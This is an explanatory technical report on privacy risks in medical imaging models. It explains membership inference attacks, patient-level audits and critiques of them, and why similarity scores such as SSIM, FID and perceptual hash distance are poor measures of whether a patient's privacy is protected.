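*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk by itself, and that the risk depends on how much the attacker had to know about the person beforehand. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to limit the memorisation of sensitive data but does not explicitly address membership inference.

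### Comparing models trained with and without the scan

A model usually makes smaller errors on images it trained on, so the simplest attack calls an image a member of the training set if the model's error on it is low. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers tested this on a model that classifies small everyday photographs in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). The attack was right about 60% of the time when half the images were members. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable. Some images are easy for any decent model, so a low error doesn't always mean the model trained on them.

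Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, corrects for this. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it. The attacker notes how confident each model is in the correct answer and fits one bell curve to each group. The last step is to look at the confidence of the model under attack and calculate:

ratio = (likelihood of this confidence among models trained with the record) / (likelihood of it among models trained without the record)

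Suppose models trained with Anna's X-ray have an average log-odds confidence score of 4, and models trained without it average 1. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model scores 3.5, that score is about 20 times as likely for a model trained with her X-ray as for one trained without it, which is strong evidence that the hospital's model trained on it.

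Another patient, Tom, has a very typical X-ray. Models average 4.1 on it when trained with it and 4.0 when trained without it. If the hospital's model also scores 3.5 on his X-ray, the simple attack would treat the two patients alike, but the ratio for Tom is 0.95, so the attacker has learned almost nothing.

### How many accusations are right

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an average can hide an attack that exposes a few people almost without error. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack found 0.0% of the members and the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4%, although their average accuracies were fairly close, at 59.4% and 63.8%.

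Even an attack with a low false positive rate can wrongly identify many people as members if few of the candidates are members. The table shows an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, used on 100,000 people.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
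| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The attack is the same in all three rows, but the rows differ in how well the attacker chose the candidates. Someone known to have been a patient at the hospital that supplied the data is much more likely to be in the training set than a person picked at random from a large city, who is very unlikely to be in it.

### An audit of individual patients

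Earlier studies found that membership inference on diagnostic models did no better than chance, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Those studies averaged the risk over all patients. In June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues reported an audit in *Nature* that measured the risk for each patient separately.

They attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and one of 377,110 chest X-rays. TUM reports that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to the models with "near-100 percent certainty".

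Their measure was an AUC for each record. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the formula:

AUC = Φ( (average with − average without) / √(variance with + variance without) )

Here Φ converts the separation between the two bell curves into a probability. Anna's AUC would be 0.98 and Tom's 0.53. In a dataset with 99 patients like Tom for every one like Anna, the average would be 0.53, so reporting only the average would hide Anna's high AUC.

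More patients were at high risk when the models were larger. Digital Health Insights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) says the share of patients for whom the attack was nearly perfect rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, but it attributes the first figure to the smallest datasets and the second to the largest models, so the comparison is unclear. The universities' accounts confirm the trend but give no numbers.

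Patients from underrepresented groups were also more exposed. Ntumba writes that such a group could be defined by disease, demographics or how the data was collected. Digital Health Insights reports that in one set of emergency department records, Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the whole dataset. Patients with cancer were 18% more common, and patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common.

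These are relative figures. If "highest-risk" means the top 1%, as Physics World suggests, then about 2.3% of the Medicaid patients' records were in that group instead of the expected 1%. The inequality is real, but nearly all Medicaid patients were outside the group.

### What makes a patient stand out

Askari and Golnari (2026) applied a similar audit to two public collections of chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They used foundation models to turn the X-rays into embeddings. For each test, they trained 200 small classifiers on the embeddings, each using a random half of the patients. The table shows results for the CheXpert collection. The linear classifier has a single layer, and the larger one adds a layer of 512 units.

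| Foundation model and classifier | AUC for diagnosis | AUC of the attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Patients with an individual AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |
| RAD-DINO, larger, short training | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |

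With RAD-DINO, the larger classifier exposed most of the patients and was no better at diagnosis. Cutting training from 30 passes through the data to five removed most of the extra leakage, though only one run tested this. On the other collection, the same classifier trained for 30 passes exposed 16.8% of patients.

The most exposed patients tended to have several findings, rare findings, or embeddings unlike other patients', but these features left most of the differences in exposure unexplained. Patients with more images also appeared more exposed, mainly because the audit scored each patient by their most exposed image, so more images meant more chances of a high score.

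Exposure was not related to how clearly a patient's embedding showed their sex, race or age group. When the researchers removed much of this demographic information from the embeddings, the attack's AUC rose only slightly, from 0.907 to 0.913.

This is consistent with the Knolle audit, because a patient from a small group can stand out even if the network encodes that group no more clearly than any other. Askari and Golnari also adjusted for group size, which would remove any risk that comes just from belonging to a small group. They note that group size partly explained the inequality in the Knolle audit.

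These audits can exaggerate the risk. An auditor usually has one fixed pool of patients and trains every model on a random part of it, so the models share many patients and differ less than models trained on fresh data would. This makes the two bell curves too narrow, and membership looks easier to detect than it is. Jälkö and colleagues propose a simple correction, which doubles the variances when each model trains on half the pool, as in Askari and Golnari's study. An individual AUC of 0.90 then falls to 0.82, but one of 0.999 falls only to 0.986.

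The correction would therefore bring many patients below a cut-off of 0.9 but leave the most extreme cases above it. It can also overcorrect, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training and not from the choice of patients.

Jälkö and colleagues found a second problem with combining all patients' scores and applying one cut-off. A false positive rate of 0.1% is then an average across patients, so it could be 1% for some and zero for others. In their experiments, this method overstated the attack's average success. Askari and Golnari combined their scores this way, so their figure of 12.4% may be too high.

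### Recognising a generator's training images

Image generators need a different test because they don't give a diagnosis with a confidence level. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately a diffusion model restores a scan, since models tend to restore their training images more accurately than other images. The attack adds more noise to a partly noised version of the candidate scan, has the model remove the added noise, and compares the result with the starting version.

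The attack ignores the smoothest patches of the scan, such as plain black background, because any model can restore them. It also ignores the most detailed patches, because no model restores very fine detail well. It scores the remaining patches by combining SSIM with the pixel error.

| Training images | AUC, pixel error only | AUC, with SSIM | Members found, pixel error only | Members found, with SSIM |
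|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.898 | 0.926 | 18.5% | 32.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.958 | 0.971 | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| Small everyday pictures | 0.880 | 0.840 | 16.2% | 8.5% |

The last two columns are for a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the earlier examples. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 29% of the chest X-ray patients flagged as members would be members.

SSIM improved the attack on medical images and weakened it on everyday pictures. The attacker already has the scan, so a high SSIM suggests that the model was trained on it, not that a picture has leaked, as it would in a reconstruction study.

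The brain MRI result is hard to interpret. The members came from 16 institutions and the non-members from a different one, so the attack may have partly detected differences between scanners. The federated MRI-to-CT study may have the same problem. The chest X-ray test avoided it by drawing both groups at random from one collection.

But the chest X-ray model had only about 3,600 training images and, judging by the number of training steps and the batch size, processed each one roughly 5,000 times. A model trained on a large collection would probably leak less. Zhao and colleagues say their training length was a compromise between image quality and overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of general patterns.

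An attack using only the model's ordinary training error had an AUC of 0.39 on the X-rays, which means the error tended to be higher for images the model had trained on. This result is unexplained, since training should lower the error on those images.

### The case that the threat is weak

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that these attacks pose little threat under realistic conditions. They set five conditions for a genuine threat and examined 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Some of the datasets contained medical records, but none contained medical images.

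| Condition | What the review requires | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | Membership reveals something new with certainty | No dataset met all the requirements |
| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Accuracy within 5% of the best available | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
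| Reliability | At least 95% of accusations right when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
| Feasible cost | At most one additional model to train | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met every condition. The review is persuasive about the older research, much of which attacked poor or badly overfitted models, but the patient-level results are harder to dismiss.

Neither the universities' accounts of the Knolle audit nor Askari and Golnari report the gap between training and test accuracy, which is used to measure overfitting. The gap is also an average, so a model with a small gap could still memorise a few unusual patients. Jebreel and colleagues themselves cite studies in which some records stayed vulnerable in models that were not overfitted. However, the effect of shorter training in the chest X-ray study supports their view that ordinary good practice can prevent much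 of the leakage.

TUM describes high-performance models as particularly vulnerable, so testing only high-performance models might not make the risk look smaller. The public accounts do not compare the audited models with the best available ones.

Accusations can be more reliable for the most exposed patients than for patients overall. Across all patients, the leakiest chest X-ray classifier narrowly fails the condition, since about 93% of accusations would be right when 10% of candidates are members. Jälkö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an attack detected one record 99.9% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with an average of 4% across records. For that record, 99% of accusations would be right at the same 10% share of members. The attacker can tell which records are this exposed, because the likelihood-ratio attack estimates both bell curves for every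 record.

The review also objects that attacks flag different people when a developer retrains the model. This is a good reason to distrust a single flag, but it applies less to patients with a near-perfect individual AUC, because that score already measures how consistently the attack works across many retrained models.

The computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) says the likelihood-ratio attack takes tens to hundreds of additional models, each requiring as much computation to train as the original. The review counts two additional models as too many, regardless of how much computation they require. That rule seems too strict for small classifiers built on a public foundation model, since Askari and Golnari could train 200 of them at once. The attacker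 can also use the same set of models to test many patients.

A developer checking a model before release needs the same amount of computation. Dodd and colleagues offer an estimate that needs less, based on the model's errors on its training and test data. For everyday images, its predictions of the attack's true positive rate were typically off by about 4 percentage points. Dodd and colleagues did not test it on medical models.

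The remaining condition, sensitive disclosure, depends on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the training data includes only part of a population, the attacker can't be sure that a matching record belongs to the target and not to someone similar. If it includes everyone, membership is already known, so the attack is pointless.

This works well for a table in which several people share the same age, sex and postcode, but less well for scans, because two patients rarely have identical ones. It also doesn't cover the case of a model trained on everyone with a certain disease. A national cancer register might include every cancer patient in the country, but an outsider who doesn't know whether Anna has cancer also doesn't know whether she is in the register.

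### What the attacker must already have

The review also requires that the attacker's prior knowledge be plausible, and the threat looks weakest on this requirement. TUM says an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question, and computers running models built on similar data. It suggests the record might come from a cyberattack. But someone who steals Anna's scan from a hospital may well get her diagnosis with it, and the scan itself may show a tumour.

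The attacker also needs the right scan. These audits tested the same records that the models had trained on, so they don't show whether the attack would work with a different X-ray of the same patient.

The likelihood-ratio attack, as Carlini and colleagues define it, also assumes the attacker knows the correct answer for the record. In the immunotherapy example, the correct answer is whether the treatment worked, and anyone who knows that already knows the patient had cancer. The universities don't address this in their accounts. Some older attacks don't require the correct answer, but Jebreel and colleagues rate them as unreliable.

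A membership attack reveals the most when the people in the training set share a sensitive trait that the scan and its label don't show. Suppose researchers trained a pneumonia detector only on X-rays of people with HIV, and an employer has Anna's X-ray and the report saying her lungs are clear. Neither shows that she has HIV, but a reliable membership attack would reveal it.

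## What does structural similarity say about privacy?

A high structural similarity (SSIM) score can indicate that an attack has worked, but a low score doesn't show that the patient's privacy is protected. SSIM averages comparisons of small regions across the whole image, so a reconstruction can reveal a diagnosis with almost no effect on the score. The score's meaning also depends on which two images the researchers compared.

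### What the formulas measure

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error, or MSE. To get it, subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Then:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. If every pixel is wrong by 25.5, a tenth of the range, the PSNR is 20 decibels. Dividing the MSE by 10 adds 10 decibels.

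Many scans have no obvious maximum value. Suppose an MRI scan has values from 0 to 1,000, but its file format allows values up to 4,095. Using 4,095 instead of 1,000 as MAX raises the PSNR by about 12 decibels without changing either image. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes new measures for generated radiology images, describes PSNR as inconsistent across intensity ranges for this reason.

SSIM compares small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels, at the same position in both images. For windows 1 and 2:

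SSIM = [ (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂) ] / [ (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) ]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, and σ², the variance, measures how much brightness varies within the window. The covariance, σ₁₂, is positive if pixels that are brighter than average in one window tend to be brighter than average in the other too, and negative if they tend to be darker. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. An image's score is the average over all windows.

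C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually (0.01 × MAX)² and (0.03 × MAX)², that keep the division stable when a window is dark or flat. They also give two completely black windows a score of exactly 1. If 40% of a head scan is black background, a reconstruction that gets only the background right can score about 0.4.

### A readable negative and a recovered lesion

Suppose a hospital "protects" Anna's X-ray by turning it into a negative, replacing each pixel value *v* with 255 − *v*. Take a window with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 40. Its negative has a mean of 127 and the same standard deviation, and the covariance is −1,600. The brightness part of the formula is almost exactly 1, and the rest is:

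(−3,200 + 58.5) / (3,200 + 58.5) ≈ −0.96

The SSIM is therefore about −0.96 and the PSNR is only 10 decibels, yet every detail is readable. A score near −1 means that one pattern is almost exactly the reverse of the other, whereas a score near zero would mean that they had little in common. An attacker can undo the reversal, just as they can reverse the answers of an attack with an AUC far below 0.5.

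Suppose an attacker perfectly recovers a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels from an image of 512 by 512, and every window that misses the lesion scores zero. An 11 by 11 window touches the lesion only if its centre lies in a 20 by 20 square around it, which is true of 400 of the 262,144 positions. Even if all 400 windows scored 1, the mean SSIM would be only about 0.0015. The attacker may have Anna's diagnosis, but the score looks like total failure. Conversely, a reconstruction that is perfect except for a missing lesion would score about 0.997 or higher.

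*Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (Azizian and Bajić, 2024) demonstrates the same problem with a photograph of a face and a licence plate. Adding noise everywhere except the face and plate gave a PSNR of 28.0 decibels, while adding it only to the face and plate gave 41.4 decibels. Someone who took the lower PSNR to mean more privacy would therefore have released the picture that left both visible.

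One remedy is to score only the sensitive region. *Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications Using Vision Language Models* (2025) does this for the private part of a photograph. *MedVAE* (2025), which studies medical image compression rather than privacy, computes PSNR inside boxes around fractures in 7,677 images. This would fix the lesion example, but it requires knowing where the lesion is. A patient's identity is not confined to one small region, since the networks that matched chest X-rays relied on the ribs, the lungs and the outline of the chest.

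### Which two images?

Researchers use the same scores for two comparisons. Comparing the original image with the protected one measures how much the protection visibly changed the image, while comparing the original with an attacker's reconstruction measures how well one attack worked. *FedPix* (2026), a paper on a federated learning method, reports the two comparisons separately, which makes its results easier to interpret.

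A protected image can look very different from the original even when much of the difference is easy to remove. Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, hid photographs by blurring them and blending them with others, then applied a standard deblurring filter. The dissimilarity from the original, defined as 1 minus SSIM, fell by 43% on average, to 0.41, which implies that SSIM rose from roughly 0.28 to 0.59.

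Comparing an image with its reconstruction is more informative about privacy, but the result applies only to the attack tried. On the same medical images, a newer gradient inversion attack scored far higher than the original 2019 attack.

An attacker may also learn something about an image without reconstructing it well. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) tests face recognition separately because reconstruction quality alone does not show whether a person can be identified. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) reports that an attacker can use an image's embedding to infer what the image shows, and concludes that making reconstructions worse is not enough to prevent this.

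### An encrypted scan that scores near zero

Al Siam and Shohan (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving AI for Encrypted Medical Imaging*, used SSIM to support a much stronger claim. They took chest X-rays and lung CT scans from two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and LIDC-IDRI respectively. They compressed the images with JPEG2000 and encrypted them with AES in CBC mode, which makes the encryption of each block depend on the one before it. Each image had its own starting value, so identical scans should not produce identical output.

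They report that a network called Masked-CNN could diagnose patients from the encrypted images almost as well as from the originals. The AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.894 on the X-rays and from 0.936 to 0.911 on the CT scans.

To check for leakage, they compared the original images with the encrypted ones and found an SSIM below 0.01. They give the perceptual hash distance only as "maximum", which is odd because unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of their hash bits. They also say that "adversarial visualization techniques" recovered nothing of medical relevance, but don't describe the techniques. They conclude that SSIM and the hash "confirmed the absence of identifiable patterns".

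The paper's list of limitations undermines this. The system used "simulated encryption workflows", and the network did not compute on data that was actually encrypted.

A network can't learn to diagnose patients from properly encrypted scans, so the one that reached an AUC of 0.894 must have had some other input. Al Siam and Shohan say the network works on "encrypted or partially masked images", but they give no privacy scores for masked images. The low SSIM and the high AUC therefore seem to have been measured on different data, and a hospital would need both results for the same data.

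The SSIM result is believable, but it is weak evidence even about the encryption. SSIM compares two pictures of the same size, and compression had already shrunk the average X-ray file from 7.8 to 1.2 megabytes, so the encrypted bytes no longer corresponded to pixels. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned those bytes back into a picture. A compressed file would probably look like noise even without encryption if its bytes were displayed as pixels.

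A very weak encryption scheme can also have an SSIM score near zero. Suppose a hospital adds the same secret pattern of random numbers to every scan, starting again from 0 after 255. A pixel of 100 with a secret number of 180 becomes 24. Every protected scan looks like noise, but anyone who has one original and its protected copy can subtract one from the other to learn the pattern, then restore all the other scans exactly. Cryptographers trust AES because decades of attempts to break it have failed, and an SSIM score adds almost no evidence that it is secure.

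### Do the scores match what people recognise?

In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested similarity scores against human judgement. They used gradient inversion to attack 14 image classifiers for each of five datasets, which covered everyday objects, faces and dogs. Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority decided whether it was recognisable. The annotators had to name what they saw in reconstructions of objects, and decide whether reconstructions of faces and dogs showed the same person or breed as the original.

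The researchers ranked the 14 classifiers by how often people recognised the reconstructions, then ranked them again by each similarity score. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday pictures, τ between the SSIM and human rankings of the classifiers was 0.29. Ignoring ties, SSIM put about 65% of the pairs of classifiers in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance.

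Two of the other scores use neural networks. One of them, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained on photographs and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower score means more similar images. Its τ on CIFAR-100 was 0.40.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of two single images. It turns every image into an embedding and compares the averages and spreads of the two collections. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks, give the formula, where ν is a collection's average embedding, Σ describes its spread and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix:

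FID = ‖ν₁ − ν₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

If an embedding were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. FID had the best τ of the established scores on CIFAR-100, at 0.56, but did much worse on most of the other datasets. The table omits the sign of the agreement because some scores rise with similarity and others fall.

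| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

With only 14 classifiers, two unrelated rankings would typically give a τ of about ±0.2 by chance, so small differences in the table mean little. But no established score did well everywhere.

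FID's poor results on faces make sense because it doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original. A generator could get an excellent FID by producing realistic X-rays that match no real patient. Wen and colleagues also found a case where FID gave a better score to the attack with less recognisable pictures, even though the other attack's pictures clearly showed faces. SSIM ranked the two correctly. For medical images, FID also depends on which network produces the embeddings. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026), switching networks changed whether a score detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be before it was detected, in 37.6% of comparisons on CT and 60.8% on chest X-rays.

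Sun and colleagues propose SemSim, short for semantic similarity, as a replacement. They trained a network on the annotators' answers with the same three-image method that others have used to match scans to patients. The original image is the anchor, a recognisable reconstruction is the positive and an unrecognisable one is the negative. SemSim is the distance between the network's embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, so a low score means more leakage. They always tested it on a dataset left out of training, and it agreed with people better than every other score in the table.

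None of the five datasets contains medical images, and Sun and colleagues warn that SemSim may do worse on images very unlike its training data. The question they asked people is also poorly suited to medical images. Almost anyone can recognise a chest X-ray, but that reveals nothing about the patient. Privacy depends on whether someone could recognise Anna or her nodule, and most people couldn't do either even from the original image.

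Three years earlier, Raynal and colleagues had found more support for SSIM. They asked 24 people to name what they saw in photographs hidden by blending and other changes. SSIM separated unrecognised pictures from recognised ones with an AUC of 0.80 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.65 for FID. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because an AUC of 0.80 means that SSIM ordered 80% of pairs correctly, and the τ of just over 0.5 that SSIM reached on three of Sun and colleagues' datasets corresponds to about 76%. SSIM therefore often tracks what people recognise in everyday photographs, but with many exceptions.

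### Medical images

These scores agree less well with radiologists' judgements. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) reports that SSIM and PSNR usually do not match the judgements of human readers of medical images. *M3-Score* cites real MRI, CT and X-ray cases in which the two scores missed local structural errors. This evidence is about image quality, not privacy, but a score that misses such errors could also miss a leak confined to a small part of an image.

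The closest medical counterpart to the work of Sun and colleagues seems to be *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (Bertrand and Cardei, 2026), which also isn't a privacy study and uses classifiers instead of human judges. Bertrand and Cardei reconstructed 520 images of breast lesions with three kinds of generative model, and the quality of the reconstructions varied widely between models. They then tested whether classifiers trained on original images could still tell benign lesions from malignant ones in the reconstructions. The table shows the best and worst of the three models.

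| Lesion | Reconstruction | SSIM | AUC, original images | AUC, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Best model | 0.988 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Masses | Worst model | 0.213 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Calcifications | Best model | 0.989 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calcifications | Worst model | 0.621 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The classifier could still make the diagnosis when SSIM was close to 1. But at an SSIM of 0.62, which many privacy studies would count as a serious leak, its performance on calcifications was close to chance. It wasn't very accurate on calcifications to begin with, so the results for masses are more reliable.

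Two features of the design limit what this shows about leakage. The generative models received each lesion's label, which an attacker normally wouldn't have, so some of the diagnostic information may have come from the label instead of the image. The classifiers had also trained only on original images, and in the image-disguising experiments such a classifier missed diagnostic information that another model could use. A low AUC here therefore doesn't prove that the information was gone.

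### Is an SSIM below 0.3 safe?

Some researchers treat a reconstructed image as safe if its SSIM is below 0.3. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold in a system that estimates how much a dataset would improve a model before the model's owner buys the data. The owner receives features computed from the seller's images and might try to reconstruct the images from them. The system therefore splits the network at a point where such an attack does badly, and the researchers call the split privacy-preserving if the reconstructions have a mean SSIM below 0.3.

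They give three reasons: earlier work on model inversion used the same figure, SSIM is "calibrated to human perception", and scores around 0.3 count as "very poor" in studies where people rate image quality. They also want their results to be comparable with those of an earlier system.

The cut-off of 0.3 has some basis. It is close to the cut-offs that worked best in the survey by Raynal and colleagues, which correspond to an SSIM of 0.34 to 0.39, and Wong and colleagues apply theirs to reconstructions, which is the more relevant comparison. But even at the best cut-offs in the survey, between 14% and 27% of the pictures that people could recognise passed as private. A cut-off of 0.3 would let fewer through, but the survey doesn't show that it would stop them all, and it covered only photographs of animals and vehicles.

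Ratings of image quality are not a reliable measure of leakage, because a picture can look terrible and still be readable. In the gradient inversion tests on everyday photographs, a recognisable picture had a far lower SSIM than one that showed almost nothing. Wen and colleagues report a similar reversal on faces. An attack they describe as performing poorly scored 0.346, while one that produced much more convincing faces scored 0.162. The lower score may be fair, since a convincing face needn't belong to anyone in the training data, but the higher one is hard to defend as a sign of leakage.

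Using the mean can also hide a serious leak. If nine patients' reconstructions score 0.2 and the tenth is a perfect copy, the mean is 0.28 and the system passes. Wong and colleagues also give the range of SSIM as 0 to 1, which leaves out negative scores. Under their rule, a photographic negative of Anna's X-ray would count as very safe, while a head scan in which only the black background is correct could fail.

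Raynal and colleagues suggest that medical images may need less protection than everyday photographs, because recognising what they show takes expertise. They did not test this, and they recommend surveying experts to set the cut-off. The suggestion also assumes that the attacker is a person looking at the image, but the attackers in the re-identification studies used networks that can match X-rays without a radiologist's help. Raynal and colleagues also consider the label itself, such as the presence of a tumour on an MRI scan, not very sensitive, though few patients would agree.

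### What SSIM is still good for

*Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, treating SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS and similar scores as indicators of how strongly a method obscures an image, not as "formal privacy guarantees". According to the paper, the scores alone do not establish that a protected image would resist reconstruction, recognition, attribute inference or membership inference. Its target for SSIM is 0 rather than the lowest possible score, so negative scores do not count as better than 0.

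They trained networks to recognise 15 kinds of animal in blurred, scrambled or otherwise altered photographs. Accuracy was 87% on the original photographs, and guessing would have been right 6.7% of the time. Even with extremely heavy blurring, accuracy was 57.1%. Inverting pixel values according to a secret key, a more elaborate version of a photographic negative, barely affected accuracy at most settings.

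In another test, a network had to put the shuffled pieces of an altered photograph back in order. It could often do this even after heavy scrambling if the researchers used the same key in training and testing, but its performance collapsed when the key changed. The network had learned regularities that the key left in every image. Comparing each protected image with its original can't reveal these regularities, because they show up only across many images.

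SSIM is still useful for measuring visible change, for example if a hospital wants to stop staff from recognising a scan at a glance. It can also compare defences if the attack, images and settings stay the same. The shadow defence lowered the SSIM of reconstructed chest X-rays, which is good evidence that it hindered the attack, but not that the patients were safe. Comparing across different kinds of attack makes much less sense. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) refuse to rank an SSIM of 0.90 against a membership inference AUC of 0.93 because the two scores measure different security properties.

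A high SSIM is also a useful warning, and Scardace and colleagues use a learned version of it to find synthetic scans that copy real ones. But the score needs a baseline, because scans of the same body part look alike. Suppose a reconstruction of Anna's chest X-ray scores 0.70 against her original. If it also scores 0.68 against other patients' X-rays, the attacker has mostly recovered what all chest X-rays have in common. If it scores only 0.30 against the others, the attacker has probably recovered something specific to Anna.

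## What does a perceptual hash distance say about privacy?

A perceptual hash distance measures how similar two images are in their coarse layout, but it reveals very little about what an attacker could learn from them. Unrelated images usually differ in about half of their hash bits, so a much larger distance suggests that the images are related, rather than that the patient is safe. A distance of exactly half is also little evidence of privacy, because a fully readable mirror image can produce it. Publishing the hashes of private scans is risky because hashes are good at finding copies of the same scan.

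### From a picture to 64 bits

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of bits. Chen, Gan and Yu explain in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) that changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different string. The hash can therefore show whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are. If a hospital changes one pixel of Anna's X-ray, the new hash will differ from the original in about half its bits, as would the hash of another patient's X-ray.

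A perceptual hash should barely change when the image barely changes. The common 64-bit version, pHash, works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to a small greyscale square, typically 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Describe the square as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A standard formula, the discrete cosine transform, gives the strength of each pattern.
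3. Keep the 64 broadest patterns, which have the lowest spatial frequencies, and find their median strength.
4. Write 1 for every pattern above the median and 0 for the rest.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose a hash used only four patterns, with strengths of 9, −2, 4 and −7 in one image. The median is 1, so the hash is 1010. If the strengths in a second image are 8, 3, −1 and −6, the median is again 1 and the hash is 1100. The two hashes differ in the second and third positions, so the distance is 2.

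### Why the largest distance is the wrong target

If the bits are independent, comparing the hashes of two unrelated images is like tossing 64 coins:

average distance = 64 × ½ = 32

standard deviation = √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4

About 95% of unrelated pairs should therefore differ in 24 to 40 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, checked this on roughly 50 million pairs of photographs. The average distance was 31.4 bits and the standard deviation 4.2, very close to the coin-toss model. Distances ranged from 6 to 54. The broadest pattern is the overall brightness, which is above the median in almost every picture, so its bit nearly always matches. This is probably why the average falls just short of 32.

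Now suppose a hospital turns Anna's X-ray into a negative. This reverses every pattern except the overall brightness. Only the brightness bit and one bit at the median stay the same, so the distance is about 62. A hospital that aimed for the largest possible distance would therefore choose the negative, even though every rib is still visible. McKeown and Buchanan suggest that a distance near the maximum might deserve to count as a match, because it is as unlikely to occur by chance as a distance near zero. If the "maximum" distance in the encrypted-imaging paper was literal, it was therefore a warning sign.

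Aiming for 32 bits isn't safe either. McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 photographs and compared each one with its original.

| Second image | Average bits that differ (of 64) | Identical hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by half | 0.1 | 94.0% |
| Heavily compressed | 0.3 | 83.9% |
| Small thumbnail | 1.6 | 39.1% |
| Watermark in one corner | 7.9 | 4.5% |
| 5% trimmed from each side | 10.8 | 0.04% |
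| Black border added | 17.0 | 0% |
| Mirror image | 31.4 | 0% |
| Unrelated photograph | 31.4 | 0% |

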